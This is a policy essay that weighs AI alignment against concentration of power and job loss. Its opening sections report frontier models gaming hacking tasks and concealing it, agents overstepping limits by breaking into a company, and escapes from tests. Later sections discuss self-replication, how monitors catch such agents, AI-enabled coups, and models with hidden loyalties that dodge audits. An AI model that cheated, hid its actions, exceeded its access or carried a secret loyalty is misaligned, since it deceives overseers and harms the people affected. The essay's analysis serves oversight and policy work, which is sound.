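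The problem extends across companies and models. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks with clear rules, all five tried to cheat without being prompted to, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that asking the models about it afterwards was unreliable, since they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They also rarely flagged the cheating in their written reasoning. The institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A model that hides or excuses its cheating makes all three harder.

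Specialists broadly agree that alignment needs research. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew up with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes AI behaviour that undermines human control as "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice". Its priorities include tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways for people to verify the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI. It takes no position, though, on whether alignment matters more than who controls powerful AI or how AI disrupts the economy.

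None of these incidents was a loss of control in the full sense, because people stopped the agents every time. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the testing organisation Apollo Research, distinguish three degrees of loss of control by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, and their example is human extinction. The Hugging Face break-in and the Philadelphia tip were both deviations. Politicians who call such events loss of control risk what Stix and colleagues call "crying wolf". A US Senate bill they quote makes this easy, because its definition of loss of control includes any system that operates beyond its intended scope.

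### Reasons for doubt

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful sceptical evidence. It reviews 19 studies of eight properties that an AI might need to escape human control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. It assesses whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property and produced results that would hold outside the laboratory.

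They rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible". Autonomous replication, a system's ability to copy itself and keep running, was rated only "speculative" because the two available studies disagreed. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is operating, was rated "weakly implausible". No study scored well on whether its results would hold in the real world.

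The rating "weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. Uuk and colleagues covered only models available up to mid-2025. The incidents of 2026 fill part of the gap they found, because Hugging Face was a real company and nobody had staged the break-in. There is now strong real-world evidence that agents cheat to score well, which Uuk and colleagues call reward hacking, but much less evidence that they try to preserve themselves. The agents at OpenAI were also running with reduced safeguards, in a test of how well they could hack.

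Self-replication is still the weakest part of the case. In the institute's controlled tests, models' success at tasks needed for self-replication rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. But as of December 2025 the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had no evidence that any had tried spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. A system that can't keep itself running elsewhere can still do a lot of damage, but people can switch it off.

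Uuk and colleagues advise regulators with limited resources not to dismiss loss of control, but also not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence. This advice is awkward for anyone who wants to put alignment first. They qualify it by noting that evidence about loss of control may always look immature, because responsible researchers can't release a dangerous system to test what it does. That's fair, but an argument that excuses weak evidence in advance could support almost any fear. Their practical advice to keep funding better tests is easier to accept than a ranking of risks would be.

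In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise that failures would be irreversible, because they expect institutions to see small failures before large ones and have time to respond. The Hugging Face break-in weakened that argument, but Narayanan and Kapoor still put containing agents ahead of aligning them.

OpenAI's findings support them on this point. These tests ran without the monitors that the company already used on much of its other work. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Adding the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. One of OpenAI's teams had seen early signs in May, but the leaders who handled the first security incident in July did not know what those signs meant.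 Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar fix, a filter that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

These findings are also the best evidence that policy can reduce the risk. Bengio and colleagues observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but that developers lack the incentives and accountability to use them. Legislators can address this without waiting for a scientific breakthrough, for example by requiring companies to monitor their internal tests as closely as their products. Better training can help too. The UK institute found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and attributes much of the difference between models to how companies train them.

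The findings don't show that the same measures will hold for much stronger systems, and the institute's November letter says there is no reliable evidence that they will. Containment is worth having in any case because even a perfectly aligned system could malfunction, as Stix and colleagues point out. But if containment is all that protects people from a misaligned system, it has to keep working as the system improves, and the agents in July got through defences that OpenAI had tested and validated.

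### Does everything else depend on alignment?

Alignment doesn't necessarily deserve absolute precedence, even if Karnofsky is right that nothing else matters if misaligned AI takes over.

Let *p* be the probability that alignment fails completely, and *V* the value of the future if it doesn't. If a future in which alignment fails is worth nothing, then:

expected value of the future = (1 − *p*) × *V*

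An alignment law lowers *p*, so its benefit is the fall in *p* multiplied by *V*. A law on power or jobs raises *V*, but that gain counts only if alignment holds, so it must be multiplied by 1 − *p*, the probability that alignment holds. Karnofsky's premise justifies discounting the gain by this factor but no further.

Suppose *V* is 100 and *p* is 10%, and the legislator must choose between two bills. The first would lower *p* to 9%, a gain of 1. The second would make a lasting dictatorship 2 percentage points less likely in the futures where alignment holds. If such a dictatorship would destroy 80% of the future's value, the second bill raises *V* by 1.6, a gain of 1.44 after the discount for *p*. She should pass the second bill, even though the premise is true. If *p* were 50%, the second bill would gain only 0.8, and the first would be better.

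The probability also limits how much a law can gain. If *p* is 0.1%, a law that removed the risk entirely would gain only 0.1. So the argument works only if the probability isn't tiny and a law can reduce it. Experts' estimates of the probability differ greatly from those produced by forecasting tournaments. Absolute precedence would put the alignment bill first however small the probability or the reduction in it.

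Karnofsky calls his own ranking "far from absolute". He thinks misalignment is a significant risk, that wider understanding would improve the odds of avoiding it, and that people underrate it compared with the more exciting question of who wins the AI race. The last of these reasons has weakened the most. The British prime minister now chairs a cabinet committee on AI and wants human control of it at the top of the G20's agenda, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Early efforts usually achieve the most, and these are already partly under way.

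The arithmetic also leaves out how *p* depends on power and work. Suppose a company finds that its new model sometimes fails to stop when instructed. The repair will take two months, and a rival is six weeks behind. If the company releases the model unrepaired and an accident follows, the race is as much a cause as the flaw. Karnofsky has the same worry about governments. An effort to make sure the United States develops powerful AI first could sacrifice caution and push other countries to start their own projects. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, even after the summer's incidents, when they paused some training and slowed some releases.

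Work matters in a similar way. Uuk and colleagues exclude from their review what they call passive loss of control, in which competition leads people to hand over more and more decisions to AI until nobody can follow them. This may already be partly true of the accounting firm with four graduates supervising its agents. If the agents produce more work than four people can check, the firm has given up both oversight and entry-level jobs in the same decision. A rule that kept more people in the work might then also improve safety, though it would be an expensive way to do so.

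So a competition law can lower the risk of misalignment, and neither concern simply comes before the other. The third premise still gives alignment some priority over economic disruption, because a government that survives can correct a bad labour policy. Alignment's advantage over concentration of control is much smaller, because an entrenched ruler may be almost as hard to remove as a misaligned AI.

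### Aligned to whom?

The British government's first guardrail for AI is that "AI does what we want", a sensible aim that depends heavily on who "we" are. Uuk and colleagues call a system aligned to someone if it pursues the objectives that person intends. A model can therefore be aligned to its developer but not to its users, or to a general but not to his country. Critics of alignment first object that success would give a perfectly obedient tool to whoever is in charge, who could be the leader of a coup. Milder misuse is already happening. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and in such attacks the AI may be doing just what the attacker wants.

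One reply is that alignment has to come before the question of who should control AI, because that choice only matters if the system obeys someone. Karnofsky is confident that it would be bad if AI systems defeated humanity and good if good decision-makers made the key decisions, but he admits that it's very hard to tell who the good decision-makers are. Two companies can each say they must build advanced AI before the other does. He suggests giving more trust to those who are willing to hurt their own chances of leading. By that test, OpenAI deserves some credit because in August it was keeping its largest planned training run on hold, at what it called significant cost. It would deserve more if it had stopped before the break-in, and a company's caution about accidents is weak evidence of what it would do with enormous power.

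Bengio and colleagues reply instead that safety research is often in the interest of all sides. The Singapore Consensus has contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from Tsinghua University, Alibaba and Huawei. They can agree that an AI shouldn't break into other people's computers without agreeing on whose goals it should serve. This is a good reason to think that alignment laws could win wide support, including across borders. But it doesn't answer the objection, because if the research succeeds, all of those organisations and the governments they answer to get more obedient systems.

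The most direct reply is to build models that refuse certain orders no matter who gives them. Such a model would refuse to help the interior ministry official find the auditors' journalist contacts, and it would still be aligned in the sense that it did what its developers intended. But Uuk and colleagues, drawing on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, describe a trade-off in which the more freedom a system has to interpret or reject a harmful request, the less its operators can predict and steer what it does. A model that refuses an illegal order may also refuse a legal one, or an instruction to shut itself off. For now, it is mostly the company training a model that decides which orders it must refuse.

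## The case for putting control over powerful AI first

If the company that trains a model decides which orders it must refuse, a lot depends on who runs the company and who can pressure them. The legislator's second group of visitors worries about this and wants legal limits on the people who command AI before anyone has AI capable enough to make those limits necessary.

Concentration of control means that a few people command powerful AI without effective checks. Someone commands an AI if it follows their orders when those conflict with someone else's. An AI counts as powerful here if it can do work that a government, an army or an economy depends on. A check is effective if people outside the small group can find out what the AI is doing and stop it.

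Market share is different from control over powerful AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025, according to figures in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). A fault in one company's models could therefore affect thousands of firms at once. But customers can switch, employees can talk to journalists and courts can order a company to stop. A secret military system with no customers could be a much worse case of concentrated control.

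Great wealth doesn't meet the definition of control either, because a billionaire who wants to rig an election has to hire people, and any of them could go to the police. Ordinary state power also falls short, at least in a working democracy, because judges, soldiers, clerks and voters can each refuse to cooperate.

Even real concentration of control isn't automatically a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts catastrophe or permanent disempowerment must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. This requirement is fair, and anyone who argues for putting control first has to explain both.

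### A perfectly obedient ministry

An official with one capable AI agent could find out which journalists had been talking to his auditors. Suppose the interior minister of a democracy replaces all forty thousand people in her ministry with such agents, and passports now arrive in a day. The agents are perfectly aligned to her. They do exactly what she tells them, never misunderstand her or pursue goals of their own, and would shut down at once if she asked.

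Then an election approaches and the polls look bad. The minister tells the agents to check every donor to the main opposition party for breaches of firearms permits, visa conditions and fire regulations, and they finish by the afternoon. Every breach they find is real, and the ministry can legally punish all of them. It never did so before because its staff could check only one case in fifty. Human inspectors would also have noticed that all the names came from one list, and one of them would probably have called a newspaper.

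The agents are working as intended, so research that made them follow instructions more reliably would only help the minister. Citizens would be less free even if she never gave the order, because their safety would depend on her good character. Philosophers in the republican tradition call this dependence domination, and argue that a slave is unfree even if the master is kind.

Developers could train the agents to refuse, but the minister signs the contract. Training them to obey the law wouldn't be enough, because each of her orders was arguably legal. The agents would also need a rule against using government powers to benefit a party, and someone other than the minister would have to be able to enforce it.

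### Why rulers need other people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives the most detailed argument that AI could let a small group seize a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change society. They start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and each group can refuse.

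In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Davidson uses Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how military coups succeed. Most soldiers don't want to fight each other, so they try to end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore need to convince each soldier that the others have already accepted the coup. They seize a radio station, announce that they have won and count on nobody objecting. A tenth of an army can succeed this way even if most of the rest prefer the old government, because those soldiers don't know how many others agree with them.

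After a coup, the plotters still have to run the country. Davidson mentions a case in Ghana where discontent grew so widespread that the soldiers handed power back to a more democratic government.

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Elected leaders who remove the checks on their own power are a bigger worry in these countries. Davidson calls the end of this process an executive coup. His clearest example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, and he sees Hungary as a recent case of the same process.

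The next premise is that AI could replace the people whose cooperation rulers need. Forethought considers AI that can control robots and surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. The report estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, companies could afford to run millions or even billions of copies by 2030. A leader with an army of machines wouldn't need to convince soldiers that a coup had already succeeded. If machines also did most of the work, strikes would lose much of their force.

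The usual corrections might fail because refusing orders, leaking documents, striking and deserting all require people whose work the ruler needs, and AI could reduce that need. AI already greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance, as *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes. But replacing soldiers and officials altogether would take far more capable AI than existed in April 2025, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge.

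### Three routes to a coup

The report describes three ways in which a small group could exploit this.

The simplest is **singular loyalty**, where developers train AI systems to put one leader's orders first. Heads of state and generals are best placed to demand this because they already have authority over soldiers and officials. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the army buys robots to replace its soldiers as tension with a rival country rises. Nobody has to be planning a coup at this point. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody makes clear which comes first.

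Davidson thinks such an arrangement would violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text rules it out, because the framers didn't plan for robot armies.

The report's main remedy is to train military AI to refuse illegal orders and to divide command over it, so that no one person can direct enough machines to stage a coup. Large operations could require approval from several officials, with a court able to veto them. More tentatively, it suggests that governments could ban the use of fully autonomous weapons against their own citizens.

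**Secret loyalty** is harder to arrange. An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the heads of AI companies are the most likely to attempt this, though officials, senior employees or foreign states could also try. The danger grows as AI takes over more of AI development, because fewer engineers see what goes into each model. Compromised systems could then pass the loyalty on to their successors, some of which might be used by the armed forces. Forethought says it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent model unnoticed with the technology of 2025.

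There is a little experimental evidence on detecting hidden loyalties. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built small laboratory models with a hidden loyalty to one politician. Tests that relied on questioning the models mostly missed the loyalty, while checks of the training data could find it. This supports the recommendation in Forethought's report that independent auditors see training data and the inner workings of models. The report also recommends security rules that bind even chief executives, and that armed forces buy AI from several independent developers. Davidson suggests letting one company's system control a robot while another company's system can switch it off.

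The last route is **exclusive access**, where a few people keep the strongest AI for themselves. Company leaders may get this almost by default, because companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. A head of state could demand it on national security grounds. Such a group could use the AI to plan political campaigns, look for legal loopholes or break into military systems. A company far ahead of its rivals might even build its own armed force without involving employees who could report it.

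Forethought proposes sharing AI capabilities more widely, to different degrees. Most people could have AI that is good at strategy, for example. The most dangerous military and hacking abilities should stay restricted, but several independent bodies should oversee them, including legislators from all the main parties. Companies should also have to disclose what their internal models can do. Wider access also helps auditors detect secret loyalties, which they might miss if their AI is much weaker than that of the company they inspect.

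### Is it as serious as AI takeover?

In an interview on AXRP, Davidson ranked coups second in importance among the dangers from advanced AI, behind a takeover by AI itself. But he thought extra effort would do more good on coups because so few people work on them. He ranked coups above terrorism with AI-designed diseases, arguing that very few people want to kill everyone, while many want more power and some of them will be in charge of advanced AI.

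Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10%, about the same as his figure for AI takeover, and called the number "very made up". He imagined two doubtful steps with a 40% chance each, which gives 16%, and then wondered whether the figure should be higher because either a company or a president could stage a coup. His estimate shows that he considers the two risks similar in size, but it is too rough for a finer comparison.

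There is better evidence that the problem is neglected. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) reports that a few dozen people work on it, and even fewer do so full-time. As of September 2025, she knew of only one public round of grants for it, worth $4 million. 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the world's most pressing but puts AI takeover first. The organisation also advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, because clumsy efforts could make things worse.

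However, neglect by researchers doesn't necessarily mean neglect by governments. Hadshar acknowledges that plenty of people in government, law and civil society already work against concentrated power in general. Power centralisation was also the second most common worry among the 272 experts in the Delphi study. A legislator will find competition laws, constitutional courts and many worried experts, but far fewer draft rules on whose orders a robot soldier should follow.

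How bad a coup would be matters as much as how neglected the risk is. Suppose the future's value is 100, an AI takeover would destroy all of it, and a lasting dictatorship after a coup would destroy 50. Suppose also that a given sum of money could lower the chance of a coup by 0.3 percentage points, but the chance of a takeover by only 0.1 points, because many people already work on preventing takeover. Spending the money on preventing a coup would then save 0.15 in expected value, compared with 0.1 for takeover, so Davidson is right that it should go to preventing a coup. If the dictatorship would destroy only 20, preventing a coup would save 0.06, and he is wrong. With these numbers, the two uses are equally good when a dictatorship would destroy a third of the future's value.

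Hadshar gives reasons to expect great harm. People who are willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits, and unchecked rulers have done terrible things. The Khmer Rouge killed a quarter of all Cambodians in four years. Human dictators eventually die, but AI systems could go on enforcing a dictator's values after his death. But AI might also make even people with no political power rich, and a ruler who felt completely secure would have less reason to torture dissidents. Hadshar doesn't find these consolations convincing, but they make it hard to say whether a dictatorship would destroy 20 or 80 on this scale.

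She also considers whether concentrated power might reduce other risks. A developer with no rivals, for instance, would have less reason to cut corners on safety. But the struggle to become the only developer could make everyone more reckless, and she isn't sure which effect is larger.

The argument for putting alignment first gave less weight to laws on power because they help only if alignment holds. Forethought's report suggests that these laws deserve more weight than that. A leader could stage a coup with AI that he wrongly believes to be loyal, and the AI could later take power from him. A law that prevented the coup would also remove one way for a misaligned AI to gain control of an army. This could lower the risk from misalignment, though nobody has estimated by how much.

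### Would anyone get that far?

Exclusive access matters only if somebody has much better AI than everyone else. Forethought notes that by April 2025, only three companies had ever led the rankings on one difficult science test. Even so, three rivals can watch one another. Davidson thinks two rivals would provide much of the protection, and suggests they could audit each other's systems for secret loyalties.

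According to the report, this protection is likely to weaken. Training costs keep rising, and governments might merge the leading projects for security reasons. Automated research could also make a short lead much more valuable. If it made AI progress ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Hadshar accepts that automated research might not speed up progress much, in which case no developer could stay far ahead.

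Short leads between AI companies make it harder for any one of them to seize power, but they do little to stop a president. If an army has replaced its soldiers with robots that obey him, it doesn't matter much whether another company's robots are just as good.

Institutions might also resist. Davidson describes several obstacles to a company keeping hidden control of military AI. An army would use hundreds of specialised systems instead of one general model, and military contractors would review the designs. Armed forces already look for foreign spies and tampering. Someone might also test an old model years later and discover its secret loyalty. Davidson thinks it might turn out to be impossible for a company to keep hidden control of something so complicated.

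AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, also suggested that an executive who can train an AI to hide its loyalty from everyone else should worry that it is hiding something from him. Even a 5% chance of this might deter someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson agreed that fear of misalignment would make some companies hesitate to put their AI in the armed forces, but he expects many to do so anyway. He also thinks a company could have much better tests of its own models than outsiders have.

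He argues that institutions may not be able to stop a coup, which could succeed if a tenth of the military's machines obeyed the plotters and the rest did nothing while people argued about who was in charge. Resistance also depends on people in the right jobs, and they could lose those jobs to AI before any crisis begins.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines a version without a crisis, in which the United States still holds elections. The parties increasingly use AI to choose their candidates, and the AI favours the companies that built it. Nobody has a job, so people vote for whoever offers the best handouts, and they are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. This is easier to believe than a drone army surrounding parliament, and much harder to ban. A court could rule on an order to fire on protesters, but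 it is hard to say which law this gradual process would break.

The largest gap in the argument is that nobody is known to have staged an AI-enabled coup. The evidence on coups consists of scenarios, past coups without AI and a few laboratory models, whereas misaligned agents have now broken into real companies. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI stopped advancing at that point, she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (November 2025) judged that AI did not yet appear to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten a nation's survival.

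The hacking abilities of the Mythos models have since weakened that reassurance. Anthropic considered its first Mythos model too dangerous for public release because it could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Coups depend on timing more than on overwhelming force, so plotters who could cut an army's communications for one night might need fewer accomplices. But the plotters would still need people or machines to take control of the country.

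Anthropic gave early access to selected partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could fix their systems before others had similar tools. This was sensible, and it makes a coup by hacking harder. It also meant that a private company decided whose systems should be protected first. The company may have chosen well, but no law set out how it should choose.

### Safeguards as a pretext

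A leader who wants control over AI companies could say that he is preventing a coup. He might warn that a chief executive has become too powerful, appoint an ally to supervise the company and end up with that power himself. Hadshar says that government oversight makes it harder for a company to seize power but can make it easier for officials to do so. Publicity about coups could also give ambitious people the idea of attempting one, or persuade them to seize power before somebody else does.

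In *All Watched Over* (2026), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, argues that two real threats did not, in hindsight, justify the freedom lost in fighting them: Soviet spies in the United States during the McCarthy period, and the terrorists the National Security Agency was pursuing when Edward Snowden worked there. He distrusts the idea that the "good guys" must win the AI race and then take charge. He thinks no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, not even well-behaved AI systems.

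Forethought's report argues that safeguards would still help even though a powerful leader might remove or abuse them. A government can't change a supplier's terms of service by itself. Safeguards that don't slow down work are also harder to abolish, because nobody can complain about delays. Many people who would seize power if they had an easy chance would not work hard to create one. And since nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful people have reason to support safeguards now.

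That last reply is weaker than it looks, because a president with three years left in office has a fairly good idea of who is in a position to seize power. The argument works better on legislators, judges, opposition parties and companies that are not in the lead, whose combined support might be enough to pass a law.

It helps to ask who would gain power from a proposed safeguard. The emergency takeover law that the legislator voted against would give one official the means for a coup, while a law that sends audit results to every party in the legislature would give nobody much power to abuse. Hadshar similarly recommends audits and transparency because people seeking power would find them hard to misuse.

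### A company, an elected leader or a foreign state

The right safeguards depend on who might seize power.

| Who seizes power | Main advantage | Main obstacle | Safeguards that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI company | Has the strongest AI before outsiders do | Has no legal command over armed forces, so must act in secret | Audits of models and training data, disclosure of internal capabilities, protection for whistleblowers, several military suppliers |
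| Elected leader | Already commands soldiers and officials, and can act openly | Courts, the legislature, elections and staff who can refuse | Divided command of military AI, refusal of illegal orders, a ban on partisan use, oversight by the legislature |
| Foreign state | Has its own spies, hackers and perhaps its own AI industry | Has to get past the target's defences and then control a hostile population | Protection against theft and tampering, independent suppliers, off-switches that people operate, shared checks among allies |

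Company leaders have the harder technical task, but *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that they may feel unusual pressure to subvert their systems when AI suddenly becomes much more capable. Governments may also be slow to notice, since outsiders might not know about the advance. Disclosure rules are therefore especially useful here. They need to cover models that a company uses only internally, because a plot could begin long before the company releases anything.

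An elected leader has less need for secrecy because he can present each step as a reasonable use of his authority. Audits for secret loyalties would find nothing, so rules about command matter more. Training AI to follow the law would help, but Filan raised a good objection to relying on it too heavily. The United States exists because some British colonists broke the law, and machines that always enforced the law could make every existing state permanent, including bad ones. Davidson conceded that even a careful version of this training might lock in too much. He suggested that in a constitutional crisis AI could follow its best prediction of how judges acting in good faith would rule.

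Outsiders may be able to do little where a leader already faces few checks. Davidson thinks China and Russia are at very high risk of an AI-enabled executive coup, or of AI entrenching their leaders' existing power, and says he feels rather hopeless about it. He thinks refusing to sell them AI would mostly just delay these outcomes, because China will eventually develop and sell its own.

A foreign state could also interfere with a country's AI. *AI Integrity* gives the example of a drone that behaves normally in tests but fails to attack the forces of the state that tampered with it. Such tampering would help an invader more than a domestic plotter, though the same defences work against both. A coup in the country with the best AI could also threaten other countries, since the new ruler might use that lead to dominate them. Hadshar suggests building data centres in democracies outside the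 United States, so that more countries have the means to run advanced AI. A British legislator might care about these foreign threats even if she trusts her own government completely.

Of the three, the elected leader seems to give legislators the strongest reason to put control first. He needs neither a long technical lead nor AI that is secretly loyal to him, and elected leaders in some countries have already dismantled much of their democracy without AI. The safeguards against him also depend more on legislation than the safeguards against the other two. People who put alignment first also have reason to support audits for hidden goals, so those may pass even if nobody prioritizes control. A rule that divides command over military AI has fewer natural supporters. A president can veto it, and has more reason to do so once the army has robots that obey him, so a legislator who wants such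 a rule should try to pass it before the army buys them.

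## The case for economic disruption first

The legislator's third group of visitors, who want help for people whose work is disappearing, make two arguments. Each concerns a different problem, and a policy can fix one without fixing the other.

The welfare argument is that people lose jobs, or never get them, and end up with less money and security. The leverage argument is that people whose work nobody needs lose the power to strike, bargain and be heard. An accountant who wants a raise can threaten to leave, and her union can threaten to shut the office. If the firm could run without her, neither threat would work, even if the government sent her a monthly cheque equal to her old salary.

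The leverage argument is a stronger reason than the welfare argument to put economic disruption first, because people who have lost their leverage may have no way to get it back. If the harm were only to welfare, disruption would resemble a deep recession, which is terrible but which governments know how to soften.

### Why it matters to be needed

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the broadest version of the leverage argument. They think economies and governments keep serving people's interests partly because of deliberate acts, such as voting, boycotts and strikes, but more because neither can function without people. Shops sell coffee because people want it and have money, and most people have money because they work. Labour has received about 60% of US national output for over a century. Governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave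 them a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

If AI did most paid work more cheaply than people, most income would no longer go to workers. A company facing a strike could run more copies of its software. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep representing its citizens. Voters might ask for a law to protect human jobs, but the companies that profit from replacing people would have more money to spend opposing it.

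In the milder of two outcomes Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich through shares or public payments but have less and less say in economic decisions. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and they struggle to afford necessities even as the economy booms. Neither outcome requires a coup or an AI that disobeys its owner, so better alignment of individual systems wouldn't be enough to prevent them.

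*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this future with countries that depend on oil revenue. Countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". One cause is that a ruler whose income comes from natural resources gains little by educating the population. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their money from AI to face the same incentive.

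But some oil states have treated their people much better than others. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each kept the same autocrat for decades. Oman expanded its public services, and child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, while the president's small circle kept the money.

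Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers set welfare policy according to what they think threatens their hold on power. AI might also remove that threat if it replaced soldiers and police, and rulers would then have less reason to provide welfare. Drago and Laine think the intelligence curse would be stronger than the resource curse because an oil state still needs people to run it and will eventually run out of oil.

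Norway is the obvious problem for the analogy. Drago and Laine count it among the states that depend largely on natural resources, and their best case for the future is a richer, more unequal and more static Norway. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and its voters made sure they got a share of the income. A government can neglect its citizens more easily when its income doesn't come from them, but good institutions can still prevent that.

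However, institutions may themselves depend on leverage. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that the advanced economies built their welfare states to stave off socialist revolution after industrialisation. Owners and workers needed each other throughout history, and he thinks human-level AI and robots would end this mutual dependence. The elite would then have reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He also worries that people who can't compete with AI will stop learning difficult skills, which would make them even easier to replace.

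Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, unlikely but bad enough to plan for. It also depends on how far AI advances. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped at systems that still needed human supervision, the supervisors would keep much of their leverage.

### What has happened to jobs so far

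The best-known evidence comes from American payrolls. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with.

The study found no sign of widespread job loss. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations had therefore fallen 19% relative to the rest, compared with 15% a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap.

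The declines in employment came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than pushing more of them out. They were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people use it more as an aid.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they note that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI spread, and that national surveys show smaller gaps. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms, so the two most popular alternative explanations can't account for all of it.

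French data look similar. The Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris studied more than 1,500 occupations and found that permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in those most exposed to AI between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. That gap of 20.8 points compares with 3.8 among workers over 50, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026* (2026) puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year.

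The French researchers also compared firms. Nearly 600 of the roughly 6,000 firms sampled reported using AI intensively. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that these firms had hired fewer young people relative to the others, but that their total employment hadn't fallen by a statistically significant amount. The researchers measured AI use only in early 2026, well after the hiring gaps opened, so they couldn't establish that AI was the cause.

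Canada is the exception. Statistics Canada used labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026 and found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures. Among people aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI (from 4% to 3.3%) than in jobs that AI could more easily replace (from 3.2% to 3%), according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, pointed to American tariffs, immigration and over-hiring during the pandemic as competing explanations for the changes in the labour market.

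Counts of layoffs make the problem look smaller still. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, which is tiny relative to the US workforce. Even this count may be too high, because companies sometimes blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, as DG Trésor, the French treasury, has noted. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*.

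### How the studies can all be right

Suppose the accounting firm that used to hire thirty graduates a year has 600 employees, of whom thirty normally leave each year. Now it hires four graduates, and only twenty employees leave because other firms are hiring less too.

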